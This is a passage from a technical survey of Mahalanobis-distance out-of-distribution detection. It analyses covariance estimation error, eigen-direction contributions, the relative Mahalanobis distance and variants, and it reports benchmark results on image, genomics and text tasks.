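The gap between training and test distances is not in itself a problem for an engineer who sets the threshold on held-out images, because estimation error inflates OOD distances too. The damage comes from the uneven errors in the eigenvalues, which make the score depend more on chance deviations along the directions with underestimated variance. For uncorrelated Gaussian features, random matrix theory gives the size of this effect. The estimated covariance multiplies the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores by 1/(1 − D/n), but it multiplies the spread by that factor raised to the power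 1.5. The approximation for AUROC becomes

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1-\frac{D}{n}}\;\frac{\delta^{2}}{\sqrt{4D+4\delta^{2}}}\right)$$

This formula lets us compare the two causes in the second experiment of Maciejewski and colleagues, where the OOD points lay 8 units from the ID mean in 2,000 dimensions. They reported a t statistic, the difference between the mean ID and OOD scores divided by its standard error. This statistic rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000. However, a t statistic also grows with the number of test points, which they increased tenfold at the same time. Dividing by the square root of the sample size removes this effect, and the results correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%, in line with the formula.

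With the true covariance, the AUROC would be 76%. Estimating the covariance from 5,000 points therefore lowers the AUROC by about five percentage points, and noise from the many uninformative directions accounts for the other 24 points of the shortfall from 100%. Neither effect matters much for a distant group. At an offset of 32, the formula gives almost perfect detection even with 5,000 training points, and Maciejewski and colleagues also found the groups clearly separate.

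Estimation error becomes the main cause of failure when there are about as many features as training points. In a test with two ID classes, 1,000 training points per class and 2,000 features, a Mahalanobis detector with a shared covariance had an AUROC of about 50%, which is chance. With so few points, the covariance matrix had no ordinary inverse. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely training points surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours, still had an AUROC above 80%. With ten times as many training points, the Mahalanobis detector came much closer to the local outlier factor.

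In another simulation with 20,000 training points, adding correlations of 0.5 among 1,000 of the 2,000 ID features raised the t statistic from 95 to 1,278 for separating uncorrelated OOD points from ID points. The correlations reduce the ID variance to 0.5 along 999 directions, while the OOD variance there is still 1. Each of those directions adds about 2 to an OOD score and 1 to an ID score. This is the same effect as in the 10% example above, but larger.

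### Simpler covariances on real networks

Maciejewski and colleagues then compared four distances on real features from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 1,664-feature DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. Euclidean distance uses no covariance. Standardised Euclidean distance divides each feature's squared deviation by that feature's variance within the class but leaves out correlations between features. The other two are Mahalanobis distances, one with a shared covariance and one with a separate covariance for each class. The train–test gap in the table is a t statistic, averaged over classes, that compares the distances of training and test images from their class centres.

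| Distance | AUROC, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Train–test gap, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Train–test gap, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 87.38% | 8.86 | 73.29% | 5.66 |
| Standardised Euclidean | 86.30% | 8.72 | 69.77% | 5.17 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 78.18% | 8.81 | 65.65% | 4.50 |
| Mahalanobis, covariance per class | 85.91% | 40.12 | 69.42% | 15.03 |

Estimation error is probably not the main reason for the near-OOD failures, because the distance with the largest train–test gap did not detect worst. That distance uses a separate covariance for each class, which for CIFAR-100 meant estimating the spread of 1,664 features from only 500 images. The distance with a shared covariance had the lowest AUROC on both pairs, 9.2 and 7.6 points below Euclidean distance, although its train–test gap was about the same as Euclidean distance's.

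Dilution more easily explains why Euclidean distance does better. Euclidean distance doesn't divide by λ_d, so the high-variance directions, along which images deviate most, dominate the sum. According to Ren and colleagues, those are the directions that separate near-OOD images from ID ones.

The advantage was not consistent on far-OOD data. With SVHN as the OOD set, Euclidean distance scored higher than the shared covariance on the CIFAR-10 network (93.00% vs. 91.13%) but lower on the CIFAR-100 network (75.21% vs. 81.82%). Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that no distance was best everywhere. They trained one network per ID dataset, so some of these differences may reflect the particular network.

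### Networks that reverse the pattern

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, which they revised in 2026, repeated the direction-by-direction analysis on large pretrained image networks. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the ID dataset. For each eigen-direction i they measured the difference between the average term for OOD images and the average term for ID images:

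$$S_i=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\!\left[\frac{l_i^{2}}{\lambda_i}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\!\left[\frac{l_i^{2}}{\lambda_i}\right]$$

Another test computed FPR95 from partial sums, once adding directions from the highest variance down and once from the lowest up. Some networks needed only a few directions to reach their best result, while others needed almost all of them.

The clearest exception to Ren and colleagues' account was a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and not trained further on the 1,000 ID classes. Its FPR95 was lowest when the score used only the lower-variance half of its directions, so in this network it was the high-variance directions that diluted the signal. With all directions included, its FPR95 averaged 53.2% over five OOD datasets, the third worst of 22 networks.

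One possible reason is that this network learned many distinctions that are not needed to tell the ID classes apart. Images within a single ImageNet class may then vary a lot along directions that separate finer categories, giving those directions large eigenvalues even though they do not help to recognise a new class. Ren and colleagues' Wide ResNet, by contrast, had learned only the ID classes.

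Janiak and colleagues also found that large values of S_i do not guarantee good detection. A version of BEiTV2, another pretrained image network, had larger S_i values when trained on ImageNet than a version trained on ImageNet-21k, but its FPR95 was no better and sometimes worse. This can happen because S_i measures only a difference between averages, while FPR95 also depends on the spread around them. In the table for Ren and colleagues' simulation, the S_i add up to 64 in every row, but FPR95 ranges from 1% to 88%.

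The spread in real features can differ from the Gaussian calculation because deviations along different directions need not be independent. Janiak and colleagues separate two sources of variation by writing the score as a product:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\lVert z-\mu\rVert^{2}\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Here μ is the nearest class mean and p_i is the share of the squared deviation that lies along direction i. In the earlier two-feature example, points A and B both have a squared deviation of 8. A deviates only along the axis with variance 9, so its second factor is 1/9, while B deviates only along the axis with variance 1, so its second factor is 1. In real networks, both factors varied substantially across ID images. They usually offset each other in part, because images with large deviations tended to deviate in directions that the score weights less. Müller and Hein identify the length of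 the feature vector as another source of variation, since it differs between ID images by more than the fitted Gaussians predict.

Low-variance directions also matter in a medical detector that Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, built on a pretrained vision transformer. They trained a small network, an autoencoder, to compress each image's features into 128 numbers and rebuild them. The detector scores the error in the rebuilt features with a Mahalanobis distance that uses a single covariance for all classes. The ID images showed cells from tissue slides, and the OOD images in the analysis of individual directions came from an unrelated kind of breast cell sample. For each direction, they divided the mean squared error on OOD images by that on ID images. This ratio was on average 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance directions, which held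 90% of the variance.

Those OOD images were far-OOD, so we would expect this pattern from Kamoi and Kobayashi's results. Di Salvo and colleagues also tested near-OOD images, from other cancer types, species and imaging settings. On these, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 83.43%, compared with 77.80% for the plain length of the error. Dividing by variance therefore seems to have helped on near-OOD data too, although they did not plot the individual directions for those images.

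*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect useful low-variance directions in networks trained on a single narrow domain. The total covariance of the features is the sum of the covariance within classes and the covariance between class means, and the latter spans at most C − 1 directions for C classes. If training shrinks the spread within classes almost to zero, nearly all the variance lies in those directions, and a new kind of image may differ mainly in the others. Euclidean distance gives those other directions too little weight, as the paper says of standard distance scores in general. The Mahalanobis distance, which the paper includes in this criticism, gives them more weight because it divides by their small variance.

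"High variance" also means different things in these works. Ren and colleagues rank directions by their variance within classes, *Beyond the Class Subspace* by total variance, and Di Salvo and colleagues by the variance of reconstruction errors. A direction that separates the classes well has high total variance but may have low variance within each class. The dilution argument holds under any of these rankings because it requires only that most directions be uninformative. One has to check whether the informative directions have high or low variance for each network and each kind of OOD data.

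### Plotting the score direction by direction

An engineer can make this check with a fitted detector, held-out ID images and a sample of the OOD images that the detector misses.

1. Compute the eigen-directions and eigenvalues of the shared covariance matrix, and sort them from the highest variance to the lowest.
2. For every image, find the nearest class mean with the full score, and compute l_d²/λ_d for each direction.
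3. Average these terms over the held-out ID images and over the OOD images, and plot the two averages against the rank of the direction.
4. Below this, plot the AUROC of the partial score twice, once adding directions from the highest variance downwards and once from the lowest upwards.

With 1,000 images and Gaussian features, each individual average has a standard error of about 0.045 when its true value is 1. Averaging over 20 neighbouring directions reduces this to about 0.01, which is enough to reveal small but widespread differences.

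| Pattern in the plot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The OOD curve is higher in some directions only, and AUROC peaks before all directions are in the sum | Uninformative directions dilute the signal |
| The OOD curve is slightly higher almost everywhere, and AUROC keeps rising | The full sum suits this kind of OOD data |
| The held-out ID curve is well above 1, especially at low variance | The covariance estimate is poor, or the network has overfitted its training images |
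| The two curves coincide everywhere, and AUROC stays near 50% | The features may not encode the difference at all |

In the third case, refitting the covariance on half the training images helps distinguish the two explanations. If the held-out curve rises sharply, the estimate depends strongly on sample size, and more training images or shrinkage should help. If the curve barely changes, overfitting is the more likely cause.

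The lower plot may support keeping only some of the directions. The engineer should choose the cut-off on one set of OOD classes and measure the improvement on another, because the best cut-off for house numbers can work poorly for unfamiliar animals.

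## Subtracting a background distance

Choosing a cut-off between directions requires a sample of OOD images, which an engineer may not have. In 2021, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Ren and colleagues presented a correction that needs no OOD images and has no setting to tune. They fit one more Gaussian to the training features, ignoring the class labels. The squared distance from an image to this Gaussian is the background distance, and subtracting it from the standard score (MD) gives the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD).

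An engineer who has already fitted MD needs three more steps.

1. Average all N training feature vectors, whatever their class, to obtain the overall mean μ_0.
2. Compute the covariance of the features around that mean:

$$\Sigma_0=\frac1N\sum_{i}(z_i-\mu_0)(z_i-\mu_0)^{T}$$

3. For a new image with features z, subtract the background distance from the distance to the nearest class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=\min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z),\qquad \mathrm{MD}_0(z)=(z-\mu_0)^{T}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

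The threshold again comes from held-out ID images, and it can be negative. Over the training set, the squared distance to an image's own class mean and the background distance both average exactly the number of features, so their difference averages zero. Checking this is a quick test of the code that would catch, for example, a mismatch in scaling. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.rmd*, the RMD module of an open-source library, does not divide the background matrix by N. That is harmless if the shared matrix is also undivided, because both distances then shrink by the same factor. But dividing only the shared matrix makes the background distance N times too small, and the result is practically MD.

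### The likelihood ratio behind the score

Each squared distance is, up to a constant, −2 times the logarithm of a Gaussian density. If p_c is the density fitted to class c and p_0 the density fitted without labels, then

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=-2\,\max_c\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)}+\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The last term is the same for every image, so RMD ranks images by a likelihood ratio. An image scores high when no class Gaussian fits its features much better than the Gaussian for the whole training set does.

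The idea came from work on generative models, which learn the probability of the input rather than of its label. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained such a model on FashionMNIST's clothing pictures and used low probability as the sign of an OOD input. On the handwritten digits of MNIST the AUROC was 8.9%, far worse than guessing, because the model gave the digits higher probabilities than the clothes. The probability depended mostly on how much of the picture was empty, and its correlation with the share of black pixels was 0.85.

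They reasoned that the probability of an image is roughly the product of a background factor and an object factor. To isolate the object factor, they trained another copy of the model on images in which they had replaced randomly chosen pixels, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroys the objects but preserves general statistics such as the amount of empty space. They then scored each image by the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's. If both models give the background about the same probability, the background factor cancels. This score raised AUROC to 99.4% on the digits, and from 9.5% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

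The 2019 method requires two generative models and a pixel replacement rate, which Ren, Liu and colleagues tuned on a separate OOD dataset. RMD uses the features of an existing classifier and fits its background model without the labels, so it has no replacement rate to tune.

### The simulation with the background removed

The effect of the subtraction can be calculated for Ren and colleagues' 2021 simulation, where only the first of 1,024 features separates ID from OOD points. That feature has a variance of 0.0625 within each ID class and 1.0625 when the classes are pooled, because the class means at −1 and +1 add 1 to the variance.

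For an OOD point from the group centred on +3, this feature adds on average 8² + 1 = 65 to the distance from the nearest class and (9 + 0.0625)/1.0625 ≈ 8.5 to the background distance, a difference of 56.5. For an ID point it adds an average of 1 to each, so the difference is 0. The other 1,023 features have the same mean and variance whether or not the labels are used, so their contributions to the two distances cancel.

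| Score | ID mean (standard deviation) | OOD mean (standard deviation) | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 1,024 (45) | 1,088 (48) | 83.13% |
| RMD | 0 (1.4) | 56.5 (14.6) | 100% |

The subtraction narrows the gap between the means slightly, from 64 to 56.5, but removes almost all of the random variation that had hidden it.

### Which directions cancel

The cancellation is exact in most directions, even when the means and covariances are estimated from a finite sample. This follows from the definitions of the two covariance matrices, though Ren and colleagues describe the cancellation as approximate.

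The deviation of a training vector from the overall mean is the sum of its deviation from its class mean and the offset of that class mean from the overall mean. In the average of the squares, the cross terms vanish because deviations from a class mean sum to zero. The background covariance is therefore

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B,\qquad B=\sum_c\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^{T}$$

where N_c is the number of images in class c and B is the scatter of the class means. With C classes there are C offsets, but their average, weighted by class size, is zero. The last offset therefore follows from the others, and B has rank at most C − 1.

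The next step is to rescale the features so that the shared covariance becomes the identity matrix, which is known as whitening and changes neither distance. Let x be the whitened deviation of an image from the overall mean, and m_c the whitened offset of class c. The background covariance is now the identity plus a matrix of rank r, where r is at most C − 1. Take the eigenvectors of that matrix as axes, and let β_j be the eigenvalue for axis j, which is the variance of the class means along the axis relative to the variance within classes. The two distances become

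$$\mathrm{MD}_c=\sum_{j\le r}(x_j-m_{cj})^2+\sum_{j>r}x_j^2,\qquad \mathrm{MD}_0=\sum_{j\le r}\frac{x_j^2}{1+\beta_j}+\sum_{j>r}x_j^2$$

Beyond the first r axes, all class means coincide with the overall mean and both variances are 1. The second sums are therefore identical, and subtraction leaves

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c=\sum_{j\le r}\left[(x_j-m_{cj})^2-\frac{x_j^2}{1+\beta_j}\right]$$

The number of classes thus limits how many directions can affect the score:

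| Training data and network | Classes | Features | Most directions that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2 | 1,024 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 512 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 100 | 640 | 99 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 768 | 768 |

The limit for CIFAR-100 is close to the 120 eigen-directions in which Ren and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images stood out. When they fitted a background Gaussian to each eigen-direction separately, the contributions of the other 520 fell to nearly zero. The two sets of directions differ, however, because a direction contributes to RMD only if the class means vary along it, regardless of its variance within classes.

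The subtraction also reduces the weight of directions it doesn't cancel. In the expanded formula, x_j² is multiplied by β_j/(1 + β_j). This factor is 0.94 in the simulation, where β is 16, but would be only 0.09 if β were 0.1. A direction along which the class means barely differ therefore has little effect on the score.

The remaining coordinates contain the same information as the class log-odds in linear discriminant analysis, the model that motivated MD. RMD therefore drops most of the quadratic term that softmax training leaves unconstrained. But RMD is still not a measure of confidence. In the earlier example with one feature and class means at 0 and 2, an input at 10 gets a class probability above 99.99999%. But the background has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the input's RMD is 64 − 81/2 = 23.5, compared with −0.5 at either class mean.

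### Shifts that RMD cannot detect

The same cancellation has a drawback, because a change confined to the cancelled directions does not affect RMD, however large the change is. Suppose we add a second class to the two-feature example, in which the first class has its mean at (10, 10) and variances of 9 and 1 along the rising and falling diagonals. The second class has the same size and shape, with its mean at (22, 22). The class means differ only along the rising diagonal, so the falling diagonal cancels.

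| Point | MD | Background distance | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class mean (10, 10) | 0 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| A (12, 12) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| B (12, 8) | 8 | 8.89 | −0.89 |
| Halfway between the classes (16, 16) | 8 | 0 | 8 |

MD gives B and the halfway point the same high score. RMD still detects the halfway point, but B now has the same score as the class mean and looks more typical than A.

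If far-OOD images mostly disturbed the cancelled directions, RMD should do worse than MD on them. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the two scores on the OpenOOD benchmark, using ResNet-18 features for the CIFAR datasets and ViT-B/16 features for ImageNet. The figures are AUROCs for each group of OOD datasets:

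| ID dataset | Near-OOD, MD | Near-OOD, RMD | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.41% | 89.83% | 90.15% | 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.86% | 80.17% | 69.29% | 82.97% |
| ImageNet | 78.97% | 80.03% | 92.57% | 92.59% |

RMD also did better on far-OOD data, even though at least 503 of the 512 directions cancel for CIFAR-10 and at least 413 for CIFAR-100. The far-OOD images must also have moved the features along surviving directions, and removing the noise must have helped more than losing the signal in the cancelled directions hurt. On ImageNet, where the number of classes does not force any direction to cancel, the far-OOD scores are almost equal. The ImageNet result agrees with the derivation but is not a clean test of it, since the network and the data differ from those in the other rows.

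The directions that RMD cancels can still hold a strong signal. In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) whitened the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and separated the 1,000 directions that best distinguish the classes from the remaining 1,048. They then scored images by their distance from the overall mean in the remaining directions only. The square of this distance is almost exactly the quantity that RMD removes. This score's average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 86.56%, nearly the same as the full MD's 86.64%.

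By FPR95, the class-separating directions worked better on SUN and Places (scenes) and iNaturalist (plants and animals), while the remaining directions worked better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Chen and colleagues did not test RMD, so its loss of performance on the last three datasets is an inference from the derivation.

Linderman and colleagues' theory helps explain when the directions are safe to discard. They use a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that always assigns some probability to a class not yet seen. In their CIFAR experiments, they assume that the mean of a new class comes from a Gaussian with covariance B, the covariance of the known class means. Images of the class scatter around that mean with covariance Σ. An image from an unseen class therefore has covariance B + Σ, the background covariance.

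Linderman and colleagues prove that the model's log-odds that an input belongs to a known class rather than a new one are approximately linear in RMD when each class has many examples and the classes are far apart relative to their spread. On the CIFAR tests, the AUROCs of the log-odds and RMD differed by at most 0.01 percentage points. RMD therefore in effect assumes that new classes differ from the known ones along the same directions in which the known ones differ from each other. This is plausible for a horse when the known classes are other animals, but less plausible for a close-up of woven fabric.

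### The 2021 experiments

Ren and colleagues tested RMD on four near-OOD tasks, two of which were the CIFAR pairs. The third, which Ren, Liu and colleagues built in 2019, uses 250-letter DNA fragments. Its ID data come from 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and its OOD data from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The fourth, CLINC, tests the detection of unknown chatbot intents.

For each task, Ren and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch, pre-trained on other data, or pre-trained and then fine-tuned on the ID classes. The networks trained from scratch were a Wide ResNet 28-10 for images and a one-layer convolutional network (CNN) for DNA. The pre-trained networks were ViT and BiT, two image classifiers; CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions; and BERT, a language model. For the DNA task, they pre-trained their own BERT-style network to predict masked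 letters.

| Training | Network | Test | MD | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| From scratch | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| From scratch | CNN | Genomics | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| Pre-trained only | ViT | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| Pre-trained only | BiT | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 81.37% | 84.60% | – |
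| Pre-trained only | CLIP | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 81.83% | – |
| Pre-trained only | BERT | Genomics | 48.46% | 60.36% | – |
| Pre-trained only | BERT | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
| Fine-tuned | ViT | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| Fine-tuned | ViT | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 99.87% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| Fine-tuned | BiT | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 94.57% | 94.94% | 85.65% |
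| Fine-tuned | BERT | Genomics | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| Fine-tuned | BERT | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

RMD beat MD in every test without fine-tuning. It gained 3.2 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 with the three pre-trained image networks, and its largest gain was 16.5 points, on CLINC. MSP is not available as a baseline in these tests because a network that was not trained on the ID classes has no softmax probabilities for them. Where MSP is available, RMD's advantage over it is much smaller than its advantage over MD. With the networks trained from scratch, RMD beat MSP by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Ren and colleagues give no range over repeated training runs.

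After fine-tuning, the gain over MD mostly disappeared. MD scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher on both ViT tests and on CLINC. For BiT on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the paper reports the same two figures before and after fine-tuning, 81.37% and 84.60%. This is probably a copying error, so the table above gives them only once.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes the features that do not distinguish classes. Shrinking those features would not be enough, because MD divides by their variance and so gives them the same average weight whatever their scale. More likely, OOD inputs lie further from the classes after fine-tuning, so the noise from those features matters less. Where MD outperforms RMD, the directions that RMD cancels may also have become informative.

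The likelihood ratio does not require Gaussian densities. Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with normalising flows, which are neural networks that model a probability density. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the class densities alone gave an AUROC of 76.10%, and dividing by the background density raised it to 78.34%. The Gaussian version scored higher, at 81.01%, although flows can represent much more complicated distributions.

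### Drift during training

The genomics results for MD depend heavily on when training stops. After 50,000 steps, the CNN classified 82.20% of ID test fragments correctly and MD had an AUROC of 66.19%. By step 500,000, test accuracy had risen to 85.71%, but MD's AUROC had fallen to 53.10%. RMD improved with accuracy and then levelled off.

Overfitting may be the cause. By step 500,000 the CNN classified 99.96% of its training fragments correctly. If it clusters each class's training features tightly, the shared covariance understates how much new ID fragments vary, so their distances become large and erratic. RMD removes the part of this variation that lies outside the directions separating the classes.

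BERT followed the same pattern during fine-tuning. MD peaked early at 77.49%, when test accuracy was 83.97%, and ended at 55.87%. That peak is higher than RMD's final 72.04%, but an engineer would need OOD fragments to identify it and would get a less accurate classifier by stopping there. The 2019 generative likelihood ratio averaged 75.5% on this benchmark over ten runs, also better than RMD's final result with either network.

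### Generated text

A program that summarises or translates text has no fixed set of classes, so it has no class means. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapted RMD to this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They average the network's internal vectors over all the words of the input, and separately over the words of the output. They fit one Gaussian to the averages from the training texts and a background Gaussian to the averages from a broad collection of web text. Each score is the distance to the training Gaussian minus the distance to the background Gaussian.

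The background now comes from different texts, so its covariance is no longer the training covariance plus a low-rank matrix. The exact cancellation therefore no longer holds, and any direction can affect the score. In effect, the score measures whether a text is more like the training texts than like ordinary web text.

For summaries, Ren, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles. Other news sources served as near-OOD data, and online discussions and dialogues as far-OOD data. The baseline was perplexity, which is high when the model gives the words of its own output low probabilities. The table gives AUROCs:

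| OOD source | Perplexity | Input MD | Input RMD | Output MD | Output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail (near) | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Newsroom, 38 publishers (near) | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories (far) | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Forum discussions (far) | 80.0% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Chat dialogues (far) | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

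Subtracting the background helped most on the inputs of near-OOD articles. A logistic regression trained to distinguish the training texts from the web texts did even better on those articles, with an AUROC of 99.7% for CNN and Daily Mail inputs. But its scores for near-OOD and far-OOD texts largely overlapped, while RMD scores placed the near-OOD texts between the BBC articles and the far-OOD texts. That ordering helps an operator who wants to accept articles from other newspapers but reject chat logs.

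RMD also improved detection on most of the translation tests, which used an English–French model trained on WMT15, a standard collection of translated sentences. On noisy Reddit comments, the input AUROC rose from 66.8% to 94.3%. The exception was legal text, where it fell from 51.1% to 38.9%, meaning that legal sentences tended to score as more typical than the ID test sentences. The legal test set had the largest share of its vocabulary in common with the training data. The model also translated it well, so accepting these sentences would have done little harm.

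Ren, Luo and colleagues then used the score to decide which summaries to show. Raters judged 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Perplexity predicted these ratings moderately well on BBC articles, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.256, but poorly on chat dialogues, where it was 0.068. Across all sources, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for output RMD. Summing each example's percentile ranks on the two measures raised it to 0.415. The combination works because perplexity responds to uncertainty about the next word, while RMD responds to unfamiliar material.

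A single Gaussian may be too simple for such features. *Rainproof* (2022), by Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, shows plots in which the encoder features of translation models form several separate clusters, even within one dataset. Fitting one mean per class reduces this problem in text classification, but a text generator has no classes. The paper's detector uses the model's output probabilities instead of hidden features, so it also works when a user has no access to the network's internal states. Other researchers have kept the Mahalanobis distance but compute it for every generated token at each layer, then train a regression on the distances to predict how reliable the output is.

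## Changing the directions, covariances or class distances used

The standard score (MD) adds up deviations along every eigen-direction, uses one covariance matrix for all classes, and keeps only the distance to the nearest class mean. Researchers have changed each of these choices, and some have gone back to using features from earlier layers. Most of these changes add a setting to tune or need more data. RMD does neither, and nor does Mahalanobis++, in which Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length one before fitting and computing MD.

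### Directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi's partial Mahalanobis distance keeps only a chosen set S of eigen-directions:

$$\mathrm{MD}_S(z)=\min_c\sum_{d\in S}\frac{l_{c,d}^{2}}{\lambda_d}$$

Here l_{c,d} is the deviation from the mean of class c along direction d. This method also requires choosing S, and no single choice suits every kind of OOD data. The highest-variance directions were unnecessary on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but the most useful on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. Even the cut-off that performed best on the test data, 76 directions, gave an AUROC of 79.72% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, below the 81.01% for RMD, which needs no cut-off.

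Kamoi and Kobayashi's marginal Mahalanobis distance keeps every direction but ignores the class labels, so it is the same as the background distance in RMD. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 52.88% for it, barely better than chance. This helps explain why RMD works on that pair, because subtracting the background distance removes much of the noise in MD and almost none of the signal.

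ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the directions that the training data hardly use with the classifier's own output. It finds the D directions along which the training features vary most, and measures the length r(z) of the part of the feature vector that lies outside them. It then treats this length as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. If s_c is the ordinary logit of class c, the OOD score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

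$$\mathrm{ViM}(z)=\frac{e^{\kappa r(z)}}{e^{\kappa r(z)}+\sum_c e^{s_c(z)}}$$

The constant κ scales the extra logit so that its average over the training images equals the average of their largest class logits. If one class has a logit of 10 and the rest are negligible, an extra logit of 8 gives a score of 12%, and an extra logit of 12 gives 88%. Unlike MD, ViM doesn't divide by the variance in each direction, so all directions outside the main subspace count equally.

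Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, tested ViM on the OpenOOD benchmark. Using a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, ViM had an AUROC of 70.89%, compared with 56.45% for MD and 78.54% for MSP. On close-ups of textures, ViM scored 87.22% and MSP 78.07%. One would expect this pattern if far-OOD images disturb the low-variance directions while CIFAR-10 images mainly disturb the high-variance ones.

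The size of the main subspace also needs tuning. Kim and Yoon tried 64, 128 and 256 directions on a validation set that included OOD images. They chose 256, the largest value they tried, for every ImageNet network, so ViM might have done better there with a larger subspace.

### Covariances

If each class has its own covariance matrix Σ_c, the score has to include the volume of the class as well as the distance:

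$$\min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^{T}\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)+\log|\Sigma_c|\right]$$

Without the second term, a class with a wide spread would give small distances to almost everything, including OOD images.

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class is difficult. With 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, so 100 classes require about 13 million. CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for these matrices to be invertible. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, which is enough for an invertible matrix with the 768 features of a ViT-B but not with the 2,048 of a ResNet-50. Even for the ViT-B, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that a deviation along the worst-estimated direction could get about 20 times its proper weight.

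Separate covariance matrices can still help. In tests by Maciejewski and colleagues, they beat the shared matrix by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and by 3.8 points on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, though Euclidean distance did even better.

A mixture model describes each class with several Gaussians. This suits a class with distinct subtypes, such as ships seen from the side and from above, but leaves fewer images for fitting each Gaussian. With three Gaussians per CIFAR-100 class, each would have about 167 images. Restricting the covariance matrices can help, for example by setting the covariances between features to zero. Linderman and colleagues instead use hierarchical priors, which pull each class's covariance towards a common one when the class has few images.

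Another remedy is to train the network so that its classes have a simpler shape. Deep-MCDD (2020), for example, learns a spherical boundary around each class, described by just a centre and a radius. This requires retraining the classifier, and tighter classes don't necessarily improve detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a training penalty on the distance between each image's features and its class centre. With the penalty, accuracy was slightly higher (93.40% versus 93.11%), but AUROC on images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes was lower (89.55% versus 90.79%).

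The result without CenterLoss comes from a single training run. Across five runs with the penalty, the standard deviation of this AUROC was 0.39 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Ray suggests that the penalty squeezes the classes together and leaves OOD images less room between them. The cause remains unclear, though, because Ray also reports that the ratio of between-class to within-class distances rose from 2.5 to 7.5, so the gaps grew relative to the clusters.

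### A threshold for each class

Another way to allow for unequal classes is to keep the shared covariance but set a separate threshold for each class, which adds one number per class instead of a whole matrix. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) used this approach on microscope images of mouse liver in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*. Their system classifies each pixel as healthy tissue, one of several known abnormalities, or OOD.

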